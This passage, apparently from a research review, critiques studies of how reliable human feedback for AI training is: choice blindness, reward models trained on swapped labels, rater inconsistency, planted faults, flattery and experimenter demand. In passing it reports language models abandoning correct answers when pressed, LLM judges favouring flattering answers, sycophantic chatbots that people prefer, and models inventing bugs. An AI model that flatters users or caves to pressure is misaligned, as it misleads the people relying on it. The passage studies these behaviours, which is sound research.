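The coding rule also affects the main result. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, counted a clear reference to the original choice as a report of the swap. Under their rule, up to 87 of Wu's 200 swaps (43.5 percent) would count as reported, instead of 9 percent.

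Some swaps were probably hard to notice because the two answers in a pair could share almost 90 percent of their text. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, which suggests that the choice was often difficult.

### Noticing a swap and saying so

Eleven of the 50 participants pointed out at least one swap during the task. Another nine described the swaps only in a questionnaire afterward. Wu counts both groups in the 40 percent who showed some awareness. Those nine account for 36 of the 182 undetected swaps, though they may not have noticed all of them at the time.

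Wu writes that demand characteristics cannot explain the result, citing *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024). That study compared 18 autistic and 32 non-autistic adults, on the premise that autistic people are less susceptible to social pressure and so should report more swaps if others stay silent out of politeness. Both groups reported about equally few, and the abstract concludes that social demands do not influence choice blindness. The discussion is more cautious. It says that choice blindness is "not solely" a reflection of social demands, and that detection may have been too rare in both groups for a difference to show. The study also gave participants a box to tick if they had not meant to choose the face on the screen, whereas Wu's participants had to write their own objection on a page that asked them to explain why the answer was better.

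Other experiments suggest that people often notice swaps without reporting them. Grassi and colleagues had 64 people choose from pairs of photographs or faces on a computer, and swapped the result on eight of 30 trials. Afterward, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. People correctly identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported. The rate was 83 percent for photographs but 29 percent for faces, which are harder to remember. Participants' pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise. In the photograph experiment, nine of the ten people who never reported a swap said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

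In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people typed their reasons, as Wu's participants did. They reported 17 percent of the swaps at the time. By the time they had answered a general question about problems with the task, 75 percent of the participants had mentioned the swaps at least once.

Trust in the experimenter also affects how often people report a swap. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) interrupted a face-choosing task with a fake computer error, which an actor fixed either confidently or clumsily. On the next swap, 44 percent of people who met the clumsy actor reported it, compared with 11 percent of those who met the confident one and 13 percent of those who saw no error. By the following swap, the difference was no longer significant. People may have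 looked more carefully after meeting the clumsy actor, or they may have felt freer to complain.

Wu also tested language models as raters and found that they can reject a false claim about which answer they chose, yet still abandon that answer when urged to reconsider. When Wu calmly and falsely told 15 models that they had picked the other answer, nine accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time. But when Wu described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time. The false claim was easier to reject because the models could look back at the conversation. When Wu removed DeepSeek-R1's earlier reasoning, the rate at which it accepted the false claim rose from 1.5 to 52 percent.

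Wu considers silent detection irrelevant in practice, because raters who notice a swap and say nothing produce "the same corrupted training signal" as those who don't notice. However, the swap in this experiment came after raters had chosen, so it did not corrupt any labels.

### Why 91 percent is not a rate of wrong labels

Wu's computer stored each real choice, as an ordinary rating platform does, before it showed some people the answer they had not chosen. The 91 percent therefore measures how often people did not correct a false statement about their choice. It could have been the same even if all 200 choices had been careful and correct.

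The study may still provide indirect evidence about preferences. If people readily defend either answer, perhaps they could easily have chosen the other one. Testing that requires asking the same people about the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

The 56.1 percent agreement with existing labels is more relevant to label quality. Suppose each pair has one correct label, and Wu's participants and the original raters both err independently at rate e. They then agree with probability

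(1 − e)² + e².

For this to equal 0.561, e must be about 0.33, so about a third of the labels would be wrong. That figure is probably too high, because two people can disagree about an answer without either being mistaken.

Wu's confidence interval is also too narrow. It treats the 200 swaps as independent, but each person contributed four, and someone who catches one swap is likely to watch for more. If detections were independent, a 9 percent rate would leave about 34 people with none, but 39 had none. Most swaps still went unreported, but an interval based on people instead of swaps has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points instead of 4, depending on how the 18 detections were spread among the 11 people who made them.

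### Swapping labels on purpose

To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu ran a separate experiment that did not use the participants' choices. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result. For a prompt x with chosen answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

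Here r is the reward model's score. The margin is the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's, and it measures how strongly the model favors the chosen answer. According to a fitted curve, swapping 16.3 percent of labels halved the average margin on test pairs for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters. Halving it for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, took swapping 32.6 percent.

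The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Pairwise accuracy changed much less, as the results for DeBERTa show.

| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently than by the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

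Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The ideal margin is then log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If someone swaps 20 percent of the labels at random, the share favoring A drops to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent and the margin to 1.05, but A still scores higher. With enough data, random swaps reverse the order only if they affect more than half the labels.

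For the same reason, a halved margin is not necessarily harmful. A developer who only wants the best answer gets the same one if all the scores shrink. Smaller scores matter when the developer weighs them, without rescaling, against something else, such as a penalty for changing the language model too much.

Changed rankings are better evidence of damage, but accuracy also fails to show them. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the reward model ranked 11.3 percent of test pairs differently, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2 percent from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance in training, since two reward models trained on clean labels would also disagree on some pairs.

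Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the clean model. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were swapped. It had to disappear at 50 percent, and did, because labels swapped half the time contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they had more answers to choose from, but this would happen even with random scores, since the highest of 64 random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of four.

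Swaps did the most harm when Wu concentrated them on closely matched pairs. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins changed 40 percent of DeBERTa's rankings, compared with 23 percent for the pairs with the largest margins. Wu connects this to choice blindness, which is more common when preferences are weak. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while raters who can't decide would get only about half of them wrong.

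### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, share Wu's concern that ratings may not express real preferences, but look for evidence in how consistently people rate similar things. They distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate them with 44 cases from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

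| Kind of response | Meaning | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rating reflects confusion or a faulty task | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
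| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | 1 | Use for training |

One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive.

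These labels are interpretations by the researchers, who acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same. PRISM's raters also scored each reply as part of a conversation, so earlier messages may explain some of the differences. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, the table does not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

They propose four consistency checks: repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing a person's ratings of related items. For repeated questions, a person's score is the share of items whose two ratings differ by no more than a set amount, such as 15 points. None of these checks would catch someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "polite".

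The rewording check used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues used three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But on average, people rated one of these requests 15 points higher than the other, so they may have seen a real difference.

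### The 18.6 percent figure

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. This result does not come from repeated or reworded questions. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same person's ratings.

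A rater who gives every privacy prompt 30 and every self-harm prompt 90 gets a score of zero. A rater who gives the mild prompts in both themes 20 and the severe ones 80 gets a score of about 1, which the researchers interpret as weak or absent preferences. But the second rater could give the same ratings every time. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's ratings should vary within a theme.

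The published figure of 18.6 percent is itself doubtful. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, although removing inconsistent raters produces only the 17 changes. Many of the prompts were also borderline by design, so small differences between groups could easily change a majority.

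The paper also says that filtering shifts the average rating by 13.2 points, but this is the gap between the more consistent half and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Repeated questions and altered answers

Repeating questions is the better way to estimate how many labels would change if people chose again. Someone who picks answer A 75 percent of the time will give the same answer twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent. Yu and colleagues secretly repeated robot clips to check this kind of consistency. People who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items in between, and suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with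 20 repeats, an agreement rate of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 19 points, which is precise enough to identify someone answering at random but not to rank ordinary raters.

Showing raters an altered answer tests whether their explanations depend on what they actually chose. This matters to developers who collect written reasons with choices, since about a fifth of the explanations on Wu's false pages defended the rejected answer. An altered answer can also change what a person prefers later, which repeated questions alone would not reveal.

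An experimenter can combine the two methods by swapping some answers and later repeating both swapped and unswapped pairs. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* did this with ten pairs of faces and found no significant difference between swapped and unswapped pairs in how often people changed their minds. With chatbot answers, the unswapped pairs would show how often raters change their labels anyway, so the experimenter could tell whether being shown the answer they did not choose makes raters change them more often.

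## Answers with faults planted in them

In the choice-blindness experiment, researchers altered what raters saw after they had chosen. Researchers can also alter answers before raters see them. They prepare two answers that differ in one known respect, such as a factual error, extra length or a more confident tone, and ask people to rate or compare them. If the answers are otherwise alike, a difference in ratings must come from that feature.

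Ordinary ratings are harder to interpret. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical questions, the preferred answers were systematically longer, even when they were no better on safety. Longer answers may also be more detailed or sound more thorough, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which of these qualities people liked.

### Twelve versions of each answer

For *Style Over Substance*, an early study of this kind, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. The answers were correct or had one minor factual error, about three minor factual errors, about three major ones, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. They checked every answer and edited those that lacked the intended fault. On dealing with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day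 and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared the answers in pairs, making 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the researchers call experts, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two answers have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first one's expected score is

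1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. The table uses the published ratings to calculate the expected score of a correct 100-word answer against each flawed one. A score of 50 percent means no preference.

| Fault in the other answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 67% | 68% |
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
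| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |

Crowd workers penalized short answers more than answers with three major errors. Wu and Aji conclude that judges prefer factually wrong answers to short or ungrammatical ones. For crowd workers, this is clear only for short answers, since they rated answers with major errors and ungrammatical answers almost the same (1025 and 1015). Experts rated answers with major errors well below short or ungrammatical ones. The experts' figures are less precise because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, which gives its share of wins a standard error of up to 9 points.

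The preference for length may also be reasonable, because a 50-word answer usually leaves out information that a rater may want.

### Missing an error or not minding it

Crowd workers' weak preference for correct answers could mean that they missed the errors, or that they saw them and didn't mind. Suppose a rater notices an error with probability d, and then chooses the correct answer with probability q. When the rater doesn't notice the error, the choice is a coin flip. The correct answer wins with probability

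(1 − d)/2 + dq.

Ann notices only 20 percent of errors but always rejects an answer when she finds one, so she chooses the correct answer 60 percent of the time (20 percent plus half of the remaining 80 percent). Ben notices every error but cares so little about them that he also chooses the correct answer only 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on either person's choices would learn the same weak preference for accuracy.

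Ann needs more time, better sources or help finding errors. Ben needs clearer instructions, or perhaps nothing if accuracy matters little for what he wants. An experimenter can tell them apart by pointing out each error and asking them to choose again. Ann would then choose the correct answer every time, while Ben would still choose it 60 percent of the time.

Wu and Aji collected some evidence on this by asking about accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Among the short answers, crowd workers gave correct ones an accuracy rating of 963 and those with major errors 955, which means they were almost as likely to favor either one. People who had noticed the errors but didn't mind them should still have called the correct answer more accurate. Most crowd workers therefore seem to have been more like Ann, or weren't checking at all.

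Raters can also show what they noticed by finding an error planted in an answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers planted one error in each of 42 worked solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and checked by hand that there were no others. They could then measure whether raters knew something was wrong and could say where. However, asking people to look for errors makes them more careful than they are when giving ordinary ratings.

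### Sounding sure

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to sound unsure or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers scored the answers' quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

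| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked fewer errors in the authoritative answers than in the unsure ones, while the researchers found more. The crowd workers' difference is better supported. The researchers' percentages correspond to 14 of 57 authoritative answers and 6 of 48 unsure ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers were also not fully independent judges, because they had designed the experiment and could see an answer's tone while checking its facts.

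Telling a model to sound unsure also raised its refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent. The answers it did give tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

Factual errors also lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did. Different people marked the errors and scored the quality, so the scorers may have missed the errors. This explanation is supported by a further comparison, in which workers who had to check for errors before scoring quality gave scores more closely related to the errors, although this is partly because the same people made both judgments.

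Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed answers to a different question. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the question. A bad general impression seems to affect people's answers to more specific questions.

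A less confident tone can help people if it reflects real uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read messages exchanged during a puzzle task and judged on a scale from 0 to 100 whether a worker had placed the right piece. With generic messages, the average rating was 77.6, and people rated right and wrong moves almost equally. With more detailed and hedged messages, the average rating fell to 56.1, but people rated right moves 27.7 points higher than wrong ones. The lower average was also more accurate, because the worker had chosen the right piece only 36 percent of the time on these puzzles.

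Another group read "self-hedged" messages, which sounded just as unsure, but this group rated right moves only 8.8 points above wrong ones. Sounding unsure is therefore not enough to help people spot mistakes. This comparison was exploratory and had about 42 people per group.

### Flattering answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more flattering, vaguer, heavier in jargon or laid out as a list. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. People did favor lists, about as much as the reward models in the study did.

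With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so people could still have a small preference for or against flattery. The raters also read replies to someone else's opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy, and praise for a stranger's insight may appeal to them less than praise for their own.

People responded differently when the reply was about their own behavior. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants read about one of four disputes from a Reddit forum and imagined being the person the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of their behavior or criticized it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

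| Experiment | Participants | How much higher people rated approving replies (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying warmth of style | 804 | 0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed source | 801 | 0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 0.46 |

The effect on quality ratings was no larger for real conflicts than for imagined ones, so a personal stake probably doesn't fully explain why the result differs from Bharadwaj and colleagues'. The two studies also tested different kinds of flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues added praise and agreement to an answer, while Cheng and colleagues changed its verdict. A warmer style had no detectable effect on quality ratings, which suggests the verdict mattered more.

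In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain how they produced the replies. For the imagined disputes, they took replies in which GPT-4o sided with the user and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them in the same style but with the Reddit users' arguments. For the live chat, they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

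The second chatbot received this instruction regardless of what the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved reasonably, and they would have been right to rate the chatbot's criticism low. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people reward a wrong verdict, if we accept Reddit's judgment.

Neither design shows whether people liked approval or disliked criticism, because neither included a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) describes an experiment that included a neutral option. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6 percent of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended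 to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

A rater may miss an error in a flattering answer or not mind it, but the answer may also change the rater's mind. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who read approving replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.1 points out of 7. Someone who now believes the verdict will rate the reply highly. Pointing out the supposed error afterward may not help, because they no longer consider it an error.

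### Bugs inserted into code

Code is useful for testing reviewers because people can agree more easily on whether something is a bug. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. After inserting each bug, the programmer described it as if they had found it in a code review. Other programmers and language models then reviewed the altered code without seeing this description.

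Raters compared each review with the description and scored from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included") whether it had found the bug. The share found is then

number of planted bugs found / number of planted bugs.

Because the scores are graded, the researcher has to decide which scores count as finding the bug. If 20 of 50 reviews clearly include the bug and another 10 receive a 4 ("I'm unsure"), the share that found it is 40 percent without the unsure cases and 60 percent with them. A written description of the planted bug also makes the raters more consistent. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more on whether a review included the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive.

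The share of planted bugs that a reviewer finds doesn't account for false alarms, so a reviewer could raise it by complaining about every line. McAleese and colleagues therefore also checked whether each review contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. The human reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Language models found substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did, but also invented more bugs. People who worked with a model's review invented fewer bugs than the model did alone.

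The researchers then took ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless" and had a model look for problems. When the model flagged a problem, a person checked the answer with the model's comments in view. In 24 percent of these cases, the person agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without such comments, they gave a rating that low only 6 percent of the time. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers the model had criticized. Still, people often objected to an error once they knew about it, which again suggests that many raters resemble Ann more than Ben.

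### Planted and natural errors

Researchers want to know how well reviewers find the errors that systems actually make, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find. Suppose a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted bugs and 12 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20 natural bugs, and the reviewer missed eight. If the reviewer finds only 30 percent of natural bugs, there were about 40, and the reviewer missed 28.

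McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than bugs that raters had previously found in ChatGPT's code. This doesn't show that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural ones in general, because the comparison leaves out the natural bugs that raters had missed. The researchers also made the planted bugs deliberately difficult by asking programmers to check that a model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

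Other planted errors have been too easy to find. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to add contradictions to scientific papers and tested whether AI reviewers could find them. All the reviewers did worse on real mistakes. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions and found that 34 percent didn't fit well with the sentences around them, which may have given them away.

Planted errors can look natural without being typical. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people mistook 84 percent of AI-written faulty programs for students' work and rated these programs more plausible than real ones, at 4.27 against 3.78. The AI's bugs were mostly neat, textbook mistakes, while students' errors were more varied and harder to classify. A reviewer who did well on the AI's bugs might still struggle with those of real students.

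Using both kinds of error is a partial remedy. Researchers know where every planted error is, so they can see which ones reviewers miss, and they can use natural errors to check whether the planted ones are representative. But finding the natural errors takes careful reviewers, who may miss the same ones as everybody else. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert errors more like those that language models make, but this would still require knowing what those errors are.

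### Changing one feature at a time

Rewriting an answer to change one feature often changes others. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate added length by expanding a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version also adds technical terms and a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day, so a rater may prefer it for the advice or reject it for the jargon.

*RATE* (2024) proposes rewriting the answer twice and comparing the two rewrites. In one example, a reward model gives −7.6 to a text that starts with a vowel and contains typos. A language model rewrites the text to start with a consonant but also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. The language model then rewrites the text again to start with a vowel, and the score stays at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them shows that the vowel makes no difference in this example. Comparing the first rewrite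 with the original would wrongly attribute the 2-point increase to removing the vowel.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method, but it removes only side effects that both rewrites share. If adding flattery makes an answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter, the two versions will still differ in length.

Smaller edits give more control. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers first rewrote 504 scientific papers to sound more or less confident, then separately edited hedges, such as "may", and boosters, such as "clearly". Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three AI reviewers, while removing boosters had a significant effect on only one. Adding boosters to the less confident versions also lowered scores, so boosters don't always help. However, these edits can make a sentence sound both hesitant and emphatic, and a reviewer may be reacting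 to that odd combination.

Isolating a feature is harder in a conversation, where a system's personality affects everything it writes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four chatbot personas. The more sycophantic ones were also less accurate or truthful when users pressured them, although their general knowledge was about the same. If people rated a sycophantic persona lower, they could be objecting to its flattery or to its mistakes.

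The cleanest method is to keep the answer the same and change only what participants are told about it. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those told it came from a person rated its quality 0.64 points higher. Since the text was identical, the label must have caused the difference. Researchers can use this method to study beliefs about an answer's source, but not errors, length or tone, which are part of the answer.

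### The experimenter's standard and the rater's

Raters may also disagree with the experimenter about what counts as a fault. One of the minor errors Wu and Aji planted was an invented meditation teacher called John Zen. A rater who wanted advice on stress could reasonably think the name hardly mattered, or have no way of knowing it was made up.

In a small test of AI code reviewers in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the share of faults found depended heavily on the kind of fault. Claude found every bug in every run on a set of five programs with textbook bugs, such as mishandling leap years. Another set of programs was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. For example, one program scheduled aircraft maintenance only after a plane had passed its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, when passing either limit should have been enough. A reviewer who didn't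 know that rule couldn't see the fault in the code. Detection of bugs like these ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was.

Experimenters can give reviewers the rule in writing, but this tests whether reviewers can check code against a rule, which is easier than noticing a fault without one. They can instead ask several specialists beforehand to judge the planted faults, and keep only those the specialists agree are faults. This makes the ground truth more reliable, but it removes the disputed cases, where raters' own standards most influence their feedback.

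## What participants think the study is about

Raters have their own ideas about what an experiment is for. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how far people will go to help a researcher. Acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favor tended to answer "Why?", while similar people who were asked after agreeing to take part in an experiment typically answered "Where?"

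In another trial, an experimenter left people alone with about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In a later version, people had to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, but they still tended to continue for several hours. Afterward, they said they had thought the task was an endurance test or something similar. These trials were informal, with only three or four people in each group, but they suggest that people will find a purpose in a pointless task.

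Orne argued that participants want the study to succeed. They try to work out its hypothesis and then, often unknowingly, behave in a way that supports it. The cues they use, called demand characteristics, include rumors about the study, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Anyone who takes the same test twice, with something in between, can guess that the researchers expect a change. Participants can make a similar guess when a scripted agent makes the same mistake twice and then does something new.

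Cues about a study's purpose can also push participants away from the hypothesis. Orne noted that participants who see too clearly what the experimenter wants may lean the other way in order to be honest. He suspected that cues have the most influence when they convey the purpose without being obvious.

Participants' beliefs can distort an experiment with a scripted agent in three ways:

- **They guess the hypothesis**, as people told that a virtual dog was "bad" may have done.
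- **They suspect the script.** Feedback then seems pointless, so they may answer carelessly or act out what they think a trainer would do.
- **They believe the cover story, and it changes their answers.** Someone who thinks an agent is learning may judge it more strictly than they otherwise would, without suspecting anything or knowing the hypothesis.

Asking participants whether they believed the story can reveal suspicion. It can't reveal how the story affected those who did believe it.

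### Paying to teach a machine fairness

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) measured the effect of telling participants that their choices would train an AI, a common cover story. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer proposes a split of $10 and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the split, neither player gets anything.

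The analysis of the first experiment included 213 people recruited on Prolific. All played 24 rounds as the responder, half with a partner labeled as an AI and half with one labeled as another participant. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In every round, these people also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer was being used for training. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

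The partners were in effect scripted agents. Each participant received offers of $1 to $6 in random order, balanced so that both kinds of partner offered the same amounts. The paper describes the human partners as participants in a separate experiment, but the balanced schedule means the researchers controlled which offers people saw. Rejecting an offer had no effect on the next one.

A second experiment added a group that was told their choices would train an AI that only other people would encounter. The table compares each training group with its control group on unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3. The last column is estimated from the published test statistics.

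| Group | People (training / control) | Test of the difference | Drop in acceptance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AI they would meet | 110 / 103 | t = 2.62, p = 0.01 | about 0.4 |
| Experiment 2, AI they would meet | 127 / 101 | t = 4.67, p < 0.001 | about 0.6 |
| Experiment 2, AI only others would meet | 107 / 101 | t = 4.99, p < 0.001 | about 0.7 |

People rejected more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI, even if they would never deal with it themselves. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair, though they note that participants may also have hoped that others would do the same for them.

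Rejecting offers cost participants very little money. They received a bonus of 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers lost about 5 cents on average. People might be less willing to teach fairness if it cost them $50.

The training groups differed from the control groups in more than one way. A picture of a webcam may make people feel watched, and a reminder in every round shows what the researchers are interested in. Some participants may have rejected low offers to look fair. A control group that saw the webcam with a neutral caption would help separate these effects.

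*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people again changed their behavior when training an AI. The researchers invited participants to play again and told them their choices would no longer be used for training. Those who had trained an AI the first time kept up their changed behavior. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, but people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

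The researchers did not ask the roughly 200 to 300 participants in each experiment about their motives, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Kool suggests that the task may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the consequences.

Three later experiments support that reading. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told participants that they were training an AI responder, which would answer proposals made in a later session by them or by other participants. Those who would be making the proposals themselves could gain from accepting low offers, both because they would get the money now and because an AI that learned to accept $1 would later let them keep $9. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. This makes it unlikely that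 they were calculating how to earn the most money, but people who wanted to look fair to the researchers would also have rejected those offers.

### The cover story is part of the treatment

The earlier formula for feedback, f = F(a, h, g) + e, included the agent's action, its history and the person's goal. These results suggest adding b, what the person believes the feedback will be used for:

f = F(a, h, g, b) + e.

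A script fixes the action and the agent's side of the history, but the cover story sets b. In most experiments, every participant hears the same story, so comparing groups within an experiment can't show how the story affected them.

This matters less if b raises or lowers all feedback by the same amount, since the differences between actions stay the same. In Treiman and colleagues' first experiment, however, people who were training an AI accepted fewer unfair offers but about as many fair ones, which widened the gap between their responses to the two. A feedback model fitted to their choices would overestimate how strongly people object to low offers when they aren't training an AI.

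Telling participants "you are training this agent" is therefore itself an experimental treatment. Researchers who want to calibrate a feedback model for a particular system need to give participants the same belief its users will have. If a company sells a robot that learns from praise, participants should think they are teaching it. If a program learns from people's ordinary clicks or facial expressions, participants should not be thinking about training. If users will first see a consent notice, participants should see it too. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that such notices may change people's behavior, and that those who consent may differ from those who refuse.

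When the intended use is unclear, researchers can test both stories, as Knox and colleagues did with their Tetris trainers. They detected no difference, which is compatible with the ultimatum game results because the Tetris trainers didn't have to give up money to teach the agent.

### Hinting in both directions

Researchers usually try to hide their hypothesis, but they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose revealing an expectation on purpose. They tell some participants that they expect a higher response than normal and others that they expect a lower one, then measure the difference between the two groups' responses.

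Let m⁺ be the average response after a hint to go higher, and m⁻ the average after a hint to go lower. The response that people would give without any pressure should lie between the two. For the difference between conditions 1 and 0, the limits are

- lowest: m⁻(1) − m⁺(0),
- highest: m⁺(1) − m⁻(0).

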